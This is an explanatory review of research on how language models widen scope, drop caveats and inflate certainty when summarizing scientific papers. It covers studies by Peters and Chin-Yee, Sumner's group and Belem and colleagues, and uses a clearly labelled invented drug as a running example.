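# Overgeneralization and dropped caveats when language models summarize research

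## What a faithful summary has to preserve

Researchers, doctors, students and journalists now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize research papers. Some summaries contain invented details, such as a number that appears nowhere in the paper, but a summary can also distort what the paper does say. A model may restate a finding about one group of patients as a finding about patients in general, turn a tentative conclusion into a firm one, leave out the conditions under which a result held, or attribute to the author a view that the author only quoted. Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice these distortions, because the topic, the numbers and the direction of the result may all be right.

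A research claim has five parts that a summary can change separately: what it states, of whom or what it states it (its scope), how certainly, under which conditions, and on whose authority. Here is an invented finding about a drug that does not exist:

> Among 212 adults over 60 with mild insomnia, those who took veltamine nightly fell asleep 11 minutes sooner than those who took a placebo. This suggests that the drug may help such patients if they take no other sedative. Harlow argues that veltamine should replace older sleeping pills, but our trial did not test that.

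A faithful one-sentence summary of the main result would be: "Nightly doses of veltamine may help adults over 60 with mild insomnia if they take no other sedative." If a model wrote instead that the patients fell asleep 40 minutes sooner, it would change what the claim states and add something that the source (the text that the model summarizes) does not contain. That is fabrication, which much of the literature calls hallucination. The other four parts can change without any such addition:

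| Part changed | Altered summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nightly doses of veltamine may help people with insomnia if they take no other sedative. | The group has grown from adults over 60 with mild insomnia to everyone with insomnia. |
| Certainty | Nightly doses of veltamine help adults over 60 with mild insomnia if they take no other sedative. | "Suggests" and "may" have gone. |
| Conditions | Nightly doses of veltamine may help adults over 60 with mild insomnia. | The limit to patients on no other sedative has gone. |
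| Authority | The authors argue that veltamine should replace older sleeping pills. | Harlow's opinion has become the authors' opinion. |

The last sentence in the table is false about who holds the opinion, but the opinion itself does stand in the source.

### The wording that carries scope and certainty

A hedge is a word or phrase that makes a statement less certain, such as "may", "suggests" or "my guess is". A scope condition is a stated limit on where a claim holds, such as a population, a dose, a period, a particular model or an assumption. "Adults over 60" and "if they take no other sedative" are both scope conditions, so there is no sharp line between widening a claim's scope and dropping one of its conditions. A caveat is any qualification that the source attaches to a claim, including hedges and scope conditions. An endorsed claim is one that the author asserts rather than quotes,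 supposes or reports. The veltamine trial paper endorses a modest claim about older patients and only reports Harlow's.

A widened scope often takes the form of a generic, an unquantified present-tense statement about a whole category. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which would no longer be a generic if it began with "many". Generics are hard to refute because they tolerate exceptions. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* points out that one boy who ignores trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks".

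This wording affects how widely readers think a conclusion applies. Peters and colleagues wrote generic, past-tense and hedged versions of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine. They asked 432 people how widely each one applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and also collected 100 responses from two chatbots. Across all the responses, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. When asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests that" and 6% chose the bare generic.

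People also tend to accept a generic when it is true of far fewer cases than they would assume from hearing it. *Generalization Bias in Science* (Peters, Krauss and Braganza, 2022) describes an experiment by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman in which people learned that, say, 30% of an imaginary species called lorches had some feature. They tended to accept that "lorches have" the feature. People who heard the generic first expected more than 90% of lorches to have it. A writer can therefore describe a minority with a generic that most people would accept as true, and leave readers believing that it applies to nearly all cases.

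Science aims at general statements, and sometimes the evidence supports them. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 model summaries with their sources, checking only whether the source had made a generalization, not whether it was justified. In this sense, a summary overgeneralizes when its claim is broader than the source's, even if the broader claim is true. If a later trial found that veltamine works at every age, "veltamine may help people with insomnia" would still misreport the earlier trial.

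ROUGE, the traditional automatic score for summaries, barely drops after such changes. It counts the words, or short sequences of words, that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary, and its simplest version gives "may" the same weight as "of". If the reference is the faithful 18-word sentence about veltamine, a summary that omits only "may" still matches on all 17 of its words. Precision (the share of the summary's words that match) is 17/17, recall (the share of the reference's words that match) is 17/18, and their harmonic mean, the usual score, is 0.97. A faithful paraphrase could read, "In mild insomnia after age 60, veltamine every evening might bring some benefit, provided the patient uses nothing else that sedates." It keeps the population, the hedge and the condition, but it shares only four words with the reference and scores 0.21. In a 200-word summary that otherwise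 matched its reference exactly, a missing "may" would lower the score by about a quarter of one percent. Newer automatic checks split a summary into separate claims and test each one.

### Exaggeration by human writers

People distort research in the same ways, so a model's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. Psychologists at Cardiff University and their colleagues produced the most detailed measurements of human distortion. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, gathered 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, together with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. Coders recorded exaggeration only where a press release or news story went beyond the peer-reviewed paper. For correlational studies, they used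 a seven-step scale from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" through "might increase" and "can increase" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk". The scale mixes what a sentence claims with how certain it sounds. Going from "associated" to "increases" turns a correlation into a causal claim, while going from "might increase" to "increases" only makes the claim sound more certain.

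Of the press releases to which each test applied, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% drew a conclusion about humans from animals, cells or simulations that the paper had not drawn. News stories mostly followed the press release. When it overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not, which makes overstatement 4.5 times as likely. Sumner's team reported this as an odds ratio of 20, which is larger because it divides the odds in the first group (81 to 19, or about 4.3) by the odds in the second (18 to 82, or about 0.2). News coverage followed 57% of press releases with an inflated causal claim and 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

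The same group then studied 534 press releases from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) found lower rates of exaggeration, 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims. Across both collections, only 14% of the press releases on correlational research carried a caveat about the causal claim. When a press release included one, 46% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not, so journalists evidently pass on some of the caveats they receive. The researchers doubted that most of the changes were deliberate hype. They suggested that writers may inflate a claim unintentionally when they try to use simpler, more direct language and shorter sentences. Any summarizer faces the same pressure to simplify.

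A later replication shows which of these measurements are reliable. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 university press releases from 2014 and 2015, with two people coding every item. Causal claims were exaggerated in 27% of press releases, much as before. Inflated conclusions about humans fell to 21%, probably because UK universities had meanwhile agreed to be open about their animal research. Exaggerated advice rose to 51% but was no longer associated with exaggerated advice in the news. The researchers blamed their definition, which counted a press officer's warning not to overindulge in chocolate as exaggeration if the paper contained no such warning. They also noted earlier evidence that readers do not consistently distinguish "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase".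 Some of what coders record as stronger claims may therefore make no difference to readers.

All three studies take the journal article as given, but journal articles overreach too. According to *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, reviewers of the 50 most-shared health articles judged that 34% of the academic studies and 48% of the media articles about them overstated the evidence for a causal relation. In psychology, DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, searched the titles, highlights and abstracts of 1,149 articles from 11 journals and found at least one generic in 89% of them. Callanan explained the term to UC Santa Cruz (2019) by contrasting what "the 5-year-olds in this study did" with the generic "what 5-year-olds do". An article counted if it contained a single generic, so the figure does not mean that most sentences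 in psychology abstracts are generic. In three further studies with 1,578 participants, the team found that participants judged generic results to be more important. A commenter on the blog post *Recently in the sister blog* (2020) noticed that the abstract reports this as a finding about "readers", which is itself a generic, since the participants were online workers and undergraduates.

DeJesus and her colleagues suspected that trained scientists write this way because wanting a broad audience may give them an incentive to trade precision for bolder claims. Peters, Krauss and Braganza propose instead that scientists share a generalization bias, a tendency to extend results from a sample to a population automatically and unintentionally. Part of their argument is that a claim has too many possible scopes to check. In a population of size $P$, a claim could hold for any of $2^P$ subsets of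 members, which is already more than $10^{30}$ for 100 people. A researcher who considers only $k$ yes-or-no qualifiers, such as being over 60, faces $2^k$ subgroups and $2^{2^k}$ possible scopes, which is 256 for three qualifiers and more than four billion for five. Some relevant qualifier will therefore always be missing.

Peters and colleagues reserve the word "bias" for overgeneralizations that people could have avoided, which excludes that unavoidable shortfall. Their main laboratory evidence concerns memory. Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues (2015), in *Memory errors reveal a bias to spontaneously generalize*, ran four experiments with 449 people. According to Peters, Krauss and Braganza, participants tried to memorize statements about imaginary animals and recalled 63.5% of the "many" statements about generalizable traits as generics. A distracting second task made no significant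 difference, which suggests that the conversion takes little effort. It is less certain that the finding extends to working scientists, since the participants came from Western countries and the animals were fictional. Peters and colleagues also concede that people with a stereotype do not readily generalize from counterexamples to it, as they should if the tendency operated regardless of context. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one the source may already be too broad, in which case even a perfectly faithful summary reproduces the overgeneralization.

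### Whether summarization is a solved problem

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the model summaries they tested contained broad claims far more often than expert-written digests from *NEJM Journal Watch*. By contrast, after people in their experiment preferred model summaries to human-written ones, Pu and colleagues argued in 2023 that models summarized so well that little was left to study. Other researchers reported that model summaries contained fewer hallucinations than human ones.

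Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets that included very long documents, science news and legal texts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each set of six summaries, one by a person and five by models, without knowing which was which. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT's and Claude's for coherence. Liu and colleagues think this split explains the earlier results, because a rater who gives one overall preference may reward fluent prose and overlook what it leaves out.

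The disagreement about hallucination is over what counts as one. Earlier studies typically treated anything absent from the source as an error, which penalizes human writers who deliberately add background. When Liu and colleagues checked claims against outside knowledge instead, human summaries scored higher on all four of their automatic measures, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. But outside knowledge is a poor test for lost caveats, because a claim broader than the source's passes whenever it is true. The faithfulness ratings are a better test, though a single score from 1 to 5 does not show whether the rater objected to an invented fact, an omitted condition or a missing "may".

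## Findings restated more broadly than the source

Most of the direct evidence on how often language models widen scientific claims comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison of 4,900 summaries, published in *Royal Society Open Science* in April 2025. They tested ten models, all since replaced by later ones. Four were in wide use when the project began in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. They added six newer models in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

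The models mostly summarized abstracts, producing 4,300 summaries from 200 abstracts. Half of the abstracts came from four general medical journals (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*), and the rest came from *Nature*, *Science* and two other multidisciplinary journals. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also summarized 100 full-length articles on clinical studies, which produced the other 600 summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee varied the prompt and some of the settings, and both affected the error rate. Unless noted, the figures below are for prompts that simply asked for a summary.

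Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication sorted every source and summary into one of two classes. A text counted as generalized if any statement of its results was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action, and as restricted otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them separately. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Coders can therefore apply the two classes consistently, but this does not show that the classes capture the changes that matter to readers.

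### Three ways to widen a claim

A summary turns a quantified claim into a generic one when it drops the numbers or the group that limited the finding. Peters and Chin-Yee give randomly chosen examples, including one from a trial of patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. The trial reported that patients on aspirin had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than those on enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations, without mentioning osteoarthritis or the 90 days.

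Changing a finding from past to present tense turns a report of what happened in a study into a general claim. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. According to ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

A summary can also turn a description into a recommendation. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" for these patients. The change is small because the abstract was already close to recommending the diet. It still counts as much as any other change, since the coding does not record size.

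### What the two scores count

Peters and Chin-Yee calculated two scores from these classifications. The first is the number of generalized summaries minus the number of generalized sources. The second is the number of restricted sources whose summaries were generalized. For GPT-4 Turbo, 108 of the 200 abstracts and 141 of the summaries were generalized, so the first score was 33, or 16.5% of the abstracts. The second score was 41. It is higher because the model also narrowed 8 generalized abstracts, which the first score subtracts.

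The net figure understates how often a summary departs from its source, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Claude 2 had a net score of about zero on the same abstracts, but it broadened 10 and narrowed 13.

Both scores are calculated over all 200 abstracts, although a model can broaden only a restricted abstract. GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of the 92 restricted abstracts (45%) and narrowed 8 of the 108 generalized ones (7%). Claude 2 did both at similar rates, 11% and 12%.

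The base matters even more because it differs so much between the two sets of journals. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized, compared with 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary ones. The measure could therefore detect broadening in only 12 multidisciplinary abstracts, since it would miss a summary that widened one of the other 88 further. The medical abstracts accounted for 30 of GPT-4 Turbo's net rise of 33. For the multidisciplinary abstracts, 83 of LLaMA 2's summaries were generalized, slightly fewer than the 88 abstracts that already were. The study is mainly evidence about medical abstracts and provides little evidence about how models treat a psychology or physics paper that already makes broad claims.

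The scores also depend almost entirely on tense, so the headline score does not count how often summaries dropped populations or numbers. A generic is by definition in the present tense, and a recommendation normally is too, so one present-tense result is enough to make a text generalized. In the published breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that went from restricted to generalized equals the number that went from past to present tense under every prompt. For GPT-4 Turbo, both numbers are 41. Its most common change was to add a generic where the abstract had none, which it did in 51 summaries. At least ten of those abstracts must already have contained another present-tense result, so the added generic did not change their class.

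### Results by model

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts in response to the plain request, so these results allow the fairest comparison of the models. The last two columns compare each model's summaries with the abstracts. Of the abstracts, 20 were generalized.

| Model | Generalized summaries out of 100 | Ratio of percentages | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 4.5 | 32 |
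| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to do worse. The six newer models averaged 52 generalized summaries each, compared with 38.5 for the four older ones. The count rose from 51 to 89 between LLaMA versions, and from 19 to 31 to 40 across Claude versions. But ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, and DeepSeek did better than LLaMA 2. Ten models from four developers are too few to establish a trend that would hold for the models of 2026.

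They also reported that six of the ten models generalized significantly more often than the abstracts and that none of the Claude models did. The two groups are not clearly separated. ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, had a p-value of 0.047, although the paper's methods section sets a stricter threshold of 0.025 for that analysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not one of the six, had a p-value of 0.064, and the two models differ by a single summary in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still broadened 22 of the 80 restricted medical abstracts. The evidence that Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept close to their sources is stronger.

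### Why an odds ratio of 39 does not mean "39 times as likely"

Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 39 for LLaMA 3.3. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. The odds of being generalized were 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the medical abstracts and 89 to 11, or about 8.1, for LLaMA 3.3's summaries. Dividing 8.1 by 0.25 gives about 32. The reported figure is 39 because their statistical model combines several prompts and adjusts for differences between abstracts.

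Neither number measures how many times as likely a generalized conclusion became. The share rose from 20% to 89%, which is about four and a half times as high. It could not have risen more than fivefold, since five times 20% is 100%, and 39 times 20% would be 780%. Odds can grow without limit because the number of cases without the outcome approaches zero as the share approaches 100%.

The size of the gap depends on the starting point. If a share $p$ of the reference texts have some feature and the odds ratio is $r$, then the share in the other group is

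$$q = \frac{rp}{1 - p + rp}.$$

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of percentages only when the outcome is rare in both groups, and generalized conclusions were common. With an odds ratio of 4.85, a starting share of 5% becomes about 20%, roughly four times as high, while a starting share of 40% becomes 76%, less than twice as high.

Peters and Chin-Yee invite confusion by describing odds ratios as "times more likely", and reports of the study added further confusion. Dolan (2025) wrote in *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies* that newer models were up to 73% more likely to overgeneralize. The 73% is a share of summaries, and it comes from LLaMA 3.3 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Under that prompt, 93 of its summaries were generalized, compared with 20 of the abstracts. That is a rise of 73 percentage points but a relative increase of 365%, so Dolan's wording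 understates the increase.

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* opens with the same figure, saying chatbots "produce inaccurate conclusions" up to 73% of the time. This presents the worst result, from one model under one prompt, as a figure for chatbots in general. It also replaces "broader than the source" with "inaccurate", although the study did not assess accuracy. Both articles also say chatbots are "nearly five times" as likely as human writers to overgeneralize, based on an odds ratio of 4.85.

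### Comparison with expert summaries

That comparison used the 100 full-length articles, each of which had a matching digest in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other experts. The models' summaries contained generalized conclusions significantly more often than both the articles (odds ratio 6.72) and the digests (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The digests did not contain them significantly more often than the articles.

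The average of 4.85 combines very different results. Two thirds of the 600 summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, either directly or through ChatGPT. The coefficients in the paper correspond to the following odds ratios against the digests:

| Summaries of the 100 articles | Odds ratio against *NEJM Journal Watch* |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, used directly | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-4, first test | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT-4, second test | 3.2 |
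| ChatGPT-4, third test | 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 29 |

The three ChatGPT-4 tests used the same articles, so the spread from 3.2 to 6.5 gives some idea of how much the figure can vary without deliberate changes. The figures for ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek are well outside that range.

The digests are also a demanding standard. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that writers in university press offices or marketing departments have stronger incentives to exaggerate, and the press releases that Sumner's group studied often went beyond the papers. The result shows that these models summarized clinical research less carefully than specialists do, but not whether they did worse than the people who write most science summaries for the public.

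### Whether broader wording is a mistake

These figures count departures from what a source says. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts the counts but objects to treating every departure as an error. He argues that abstracts are the most compressed and cautious part of a paper. In the discussion section, the same researchers interpret their results, connect them to earlier work and speculate about mechanisms, and they often generalize further than the models did. Readers expect a summary to include some of this interpretation, so a summary that goes beyond the abstract might exaggerate the evidence or might draw an inference that most informed readers would accept. Peters and Chin-Yee offer no way to tell these cases apart, and Grawitch concludes that they measured how faithful the summaries were to the text but did not show that the models distorted the evidence.

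Peters and Chin-Yee concede in their paper that a broad claim can be justified, but they argue that when a user asks only for a summary, it should be judged against the source. A study's researchers may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it, and a summary that makes the claim anyway hides that decision. Someone who reads only "the treatment is effective" cannot tell whether the researchers or the model drew that conclusion.

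Grawitch's description of abstracts as cautious and discussions as expansive is too general. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. These are a model's ratings, and the strength of a claim is not the same as its scope, but they do not fit Grawitch's description. Neither do the 88 generalized abstracts from multidisciplinary journals. Even when models summarized full-length articles instead of abstracts, they produced generalized conclusions more often than the articles did.

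Grawitch illustrates a shift in tense with "participants reported lower anxiety after the intervention" becoming "the intervention reduces anxiety". The rewording also adds a claim that the intervention caused the improvement, although anxiety might have fallen without any treatment.

His objection has more force for the medical abstracts, which produced most of the measured errors. Peters and Chin-Yee note that leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results, so part of the gap between 20 generalized abstracts in medicine and 88 elsewhere may reflect style. When a model's summary switches to the present tense, it may depart from that convention without broadening the claim.

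Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The generalizations did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal, and it used only one article and no systematic coding, so it cannot show that later models have improved. But it is one of the few checks on models newer than the ten in the study, and no published replication appears to cover models released in 2026.

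### How people and models interpret the wording

Whether a change of tense matters depends partly on how readers interpret it. Peters and colleagues provide some evidence from a survey of 432 people and two chatbots, in which respondents took past-tense and hedged conclusions to apply less widely than generics. Most of the hedged conclusions were generics preceded by "the study suggests that".

The ratings suggest that some of the changes counted as overgeneralizations in the 2025 study are more serious than others. Changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" replaces the wording that readers interpret most narrowly with the one they interpret most broadly. But the average rating for "the study suggests that the drug reduces pain" differs from that of the past-tense original by only 0.06 points on the five-point scale. The 2025 coding treats both summaries as overgeneralized.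 Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the broader claims often contained hedges, and four of the nine examples they printed use "suggest" or "suggests".

The averages conceal large differences between groups. Peters and colleagues compared everyone with laypeople, whom they defined as people with at most an undergraduate degree. This table gives the differences for bare generics, in points on the five-point scales:

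| Group | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The researchers predicted that laypeople would give higher ratings than both the scientists and the models, but they were wrong about the models. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, although there were only 39 such experts. All 18 conclusions came from psychology and medicine, so the researchers think that knowledge of a field, rather than advanced education in general, makes people cautious about its generics.

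Psychologists lowered their ratings for past-tense versions by about half a point more than laypeople did. The published coefficients and group sizes imply that ratings fell by roughly a quarter of a point among laypeople, roughly three quarters among psychologists, and hardly at all among the chatbots. When a scientist writes "reduced" to signal a limited finding, colleagues are more likely to notice than the general public.

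*Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found an even weaker effect in an experiment on headlines. Readers rated generic headlines as slightly more generalizable than headlines with the word "some", but no more generalizable than headlines in the past tense. Peters and colleagues suggest that their result differs because they surveyed experts as well as laypeople. Either way, a summary entirely in the past tense could score perfectly on the 2025 measure and still leave many lay readers with too broad an impression. The headline experiment suggests that explicit limits, such as "some" or a named group of patients, may help more than the past tense.

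Peters and colleagues collected the chatbots' ratings from 50 runs of each model, which are not comparable to ratings from 50 independent readers. The ratings may also reflect knowledge about the subject, not just the wording. DeepSeek often justified a high rating by citing other research or a scientific consensus, which could be reasonable for a claim such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Rating a sentence also differs from writing a summary, and the survey did not test whether a model that gives generics high ratings also writes more of them.

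The survey asked both people and models which wording they would choose to report a result. ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic in 26 of its 50 responses, often because it was direct or easy for non-experts to use. Only 6% of the people who stated a preference picked it. DeepSeek picked it twice and otherwise chose "this study suggests that" or the past tense.

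## Tentative claims restated as certain

A summary that changes "may help" to "helps" keeps the scope of a finding but removes the doubt about it. Peters and Chin-Yee's coding cannot detect this change, because both versions are in the present tense. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They define certainty distortion as a change in how certain a claim sounds after a model rewrites it, when the rest of its meaning stays the same. They call an increase in certainty inflation and a decrease deflation. In most of their experiments, models rewrote single sentences instead of summarizing whole papers. A model has less room to add or drop content in one sentence, so changes in certainty are easier to isolate.

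### Definition and a worked example

Suppose that $c(x)$ is the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, from 0 to 1. For a source $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$, the difference is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o).$$

The certainty distortion (CD) of a dataset $D$ is the share of pairs in which this difference is not zero:

$$\mathrm{CD}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_o, x_M) \sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}[\delta(x_o, x_M) \neq 0]\big].$$

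$\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. CD is the sum of an upward part, CD-↑, which replaces "$\neq 0$" with "$> 0$", and a downward part, CD-↓, which replaces it with "$< 0$".

Nobody can read $c(x)$ off a page, so Belem and colleagues estimated the difference directly, on a scale from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain). Here are five invented pairs with plausible scores:

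| Source | Rewrite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Veltamine may shorten the time it takes to fall asleep. | Veltamine shortens the time it takes to fall asleep. | 2 |
| The results suggest that the effect fades after a month. | The results indicate that the effect fades after a month. | 1 |
| Patients on veltamine fell asleep 11 minutes sooner. | Those who took veltamine were asleep 11 minutes earlier. | 0 |
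| Veltamine helps adults over 60 with mild insomnia. | Veltamine helps people with insomnia. | 0 |
| The trial shows that older patients tolerate the drug. | The trial suggests that older patients tolerate the drug. | −1 |

Two of the five rewrites inflate certainty (40%) and one deflates it (20%), so CD is 60% and the ratio of inflation to deflation is 2. CD counts changes in both directions, whereas they cancel out in Peters and Chin-Yee's net score. The pair about adults over 60 scores 0 because the rewrite widens the claim without making it sound more certain. CD also doesn't measure the size of a change, so changing "suggest" to "indicate" counts as much as deleting "may".

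### How the judge model compares two texts

Belem and colleagues used 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased each scientific finding and also rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also simplified it for a patient. GPT-5.4 mini then served as the judge model, meaning a language model that takes the place of a human rater:

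1. The judge receives the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", with nothing to show which is which.
2. It reasons about the wording that makes each text sound certain or uncertain, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No clear difference" to "Clearly B".
3. It compares the same texts again in the opposite order, because judge models sometimes favor a text for its position.
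4. The researchers combine the two answers. If both favor the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer stands. If they favor opposite texts, the pair counts as inconsistent, not as inflated or deflated.

The judge gave conflicting answers for 7% to 13% of the scientific paraphrases and 10% to 18% of the news rewrites, depending on which model wrote the text. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, reviewed these conflicts and called about half of them ties.

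The researchers compared texts in pairs because older classifiers, which score one sentence at a time, left little room for the score to rise when a claim became more certain. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 after the verb was changed to "strongly support".

To check that the judge could detect known changes, the researchers had other models edit sentences to sound more, less or equally certain. With an earlier version of its prompt, the judge identified 91 of 100 increases and 99 of 100 decreases. Of 100 pairs that should have been equally certain, it called 62 ties, gave inconsistent answers for 25 and reported a change in 13, nine of them upward. Some of the 13 may be real differences, since three of the researchers agreed much less when labelling such pairs themselves (kappa 0.22) than when labelling deliberate increases and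 decreases (about 0.74). Even so, where the measured distortion rate is only 12% or 13%, much of it could be judging error.

### What low human agreement implies

People disagreed about many of the comparisons. Belem and colleagues recruited 138 adults in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree and excluded nine after quality checks. The remaining 129 each rated 20 of the 240 pairs, so each pair got about 11 ratings. The raters' agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Certainty is also hard to rate one finding at a time. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which used that format, the average correlation between raters was 0.44.

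The judge's ratings were still closer to average opinion than the typical person's were. Belem and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the mean of everyone else's using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated orderings and 1 for identical ones. The average correlation was 0.34 for people and 0.47 for the judge.

The judge's ratings correlate only moderately with average opinion, which limits how every percentage in the study can be interpreted. A distortion rate of 50% means that the judge detected some difference in half of the sentences, not that a typical reader would notice a change in half of them. Many readers would see no difference, and some would see the opposite one. Comparisons between models or tasks are safer than the absolute rates because the same judge scored them all.

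Random error also affects the balance between inflation and deflation less than it affects the total. If the judge reports nonexistent changes equally often in both directions, the total rises and the ratio of inflation to deflation moves toward 1. For example, if the true rates were 30% and 15%, adding ten percentage points of error to each would lower the ratio from 2 to 1.6, making the real imbalance look smaller. A judge biased toward reporting increases, as the nine upward errors out of 13 might indicate, could show an imbalance where none exists.

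The rates depend on how large a change must be to count. For the news rewrites, 44% to 75% of each model's outputs showed some change in certainty, but only 4.3% to 15.6% showed a change that the judge called clear, so most of the changes were slight. Four of the five models still had more clear increases than clear decreases. A classifier trained on Wührl and colleagues' ratings gave rates in between, from 29% to 42%.

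### Results for single sentences

The models produced their rewrites between March and May 2026. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed. The last two give the ratio of inflation to deflation across both tasks in each field.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
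| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it, on both scientific and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 inflated and deflated it roughly equally often on scientific sentences. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano inflated certainty three times as often as it deflated it, while Llama 3.3 was the only model that deflated it more often than it inflated it.

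Some changes are easy to recognize. One paper stated that the happiness parents feel after a birth "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini's paraphrase changed this to "is". Another reported studies that "provide evidence that" growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude's news version read, "Scientists have discovered that growth factor treatment can trigger regenerative healing". GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that". It generally stayed close to the source's wording, which helps explain its low rate.

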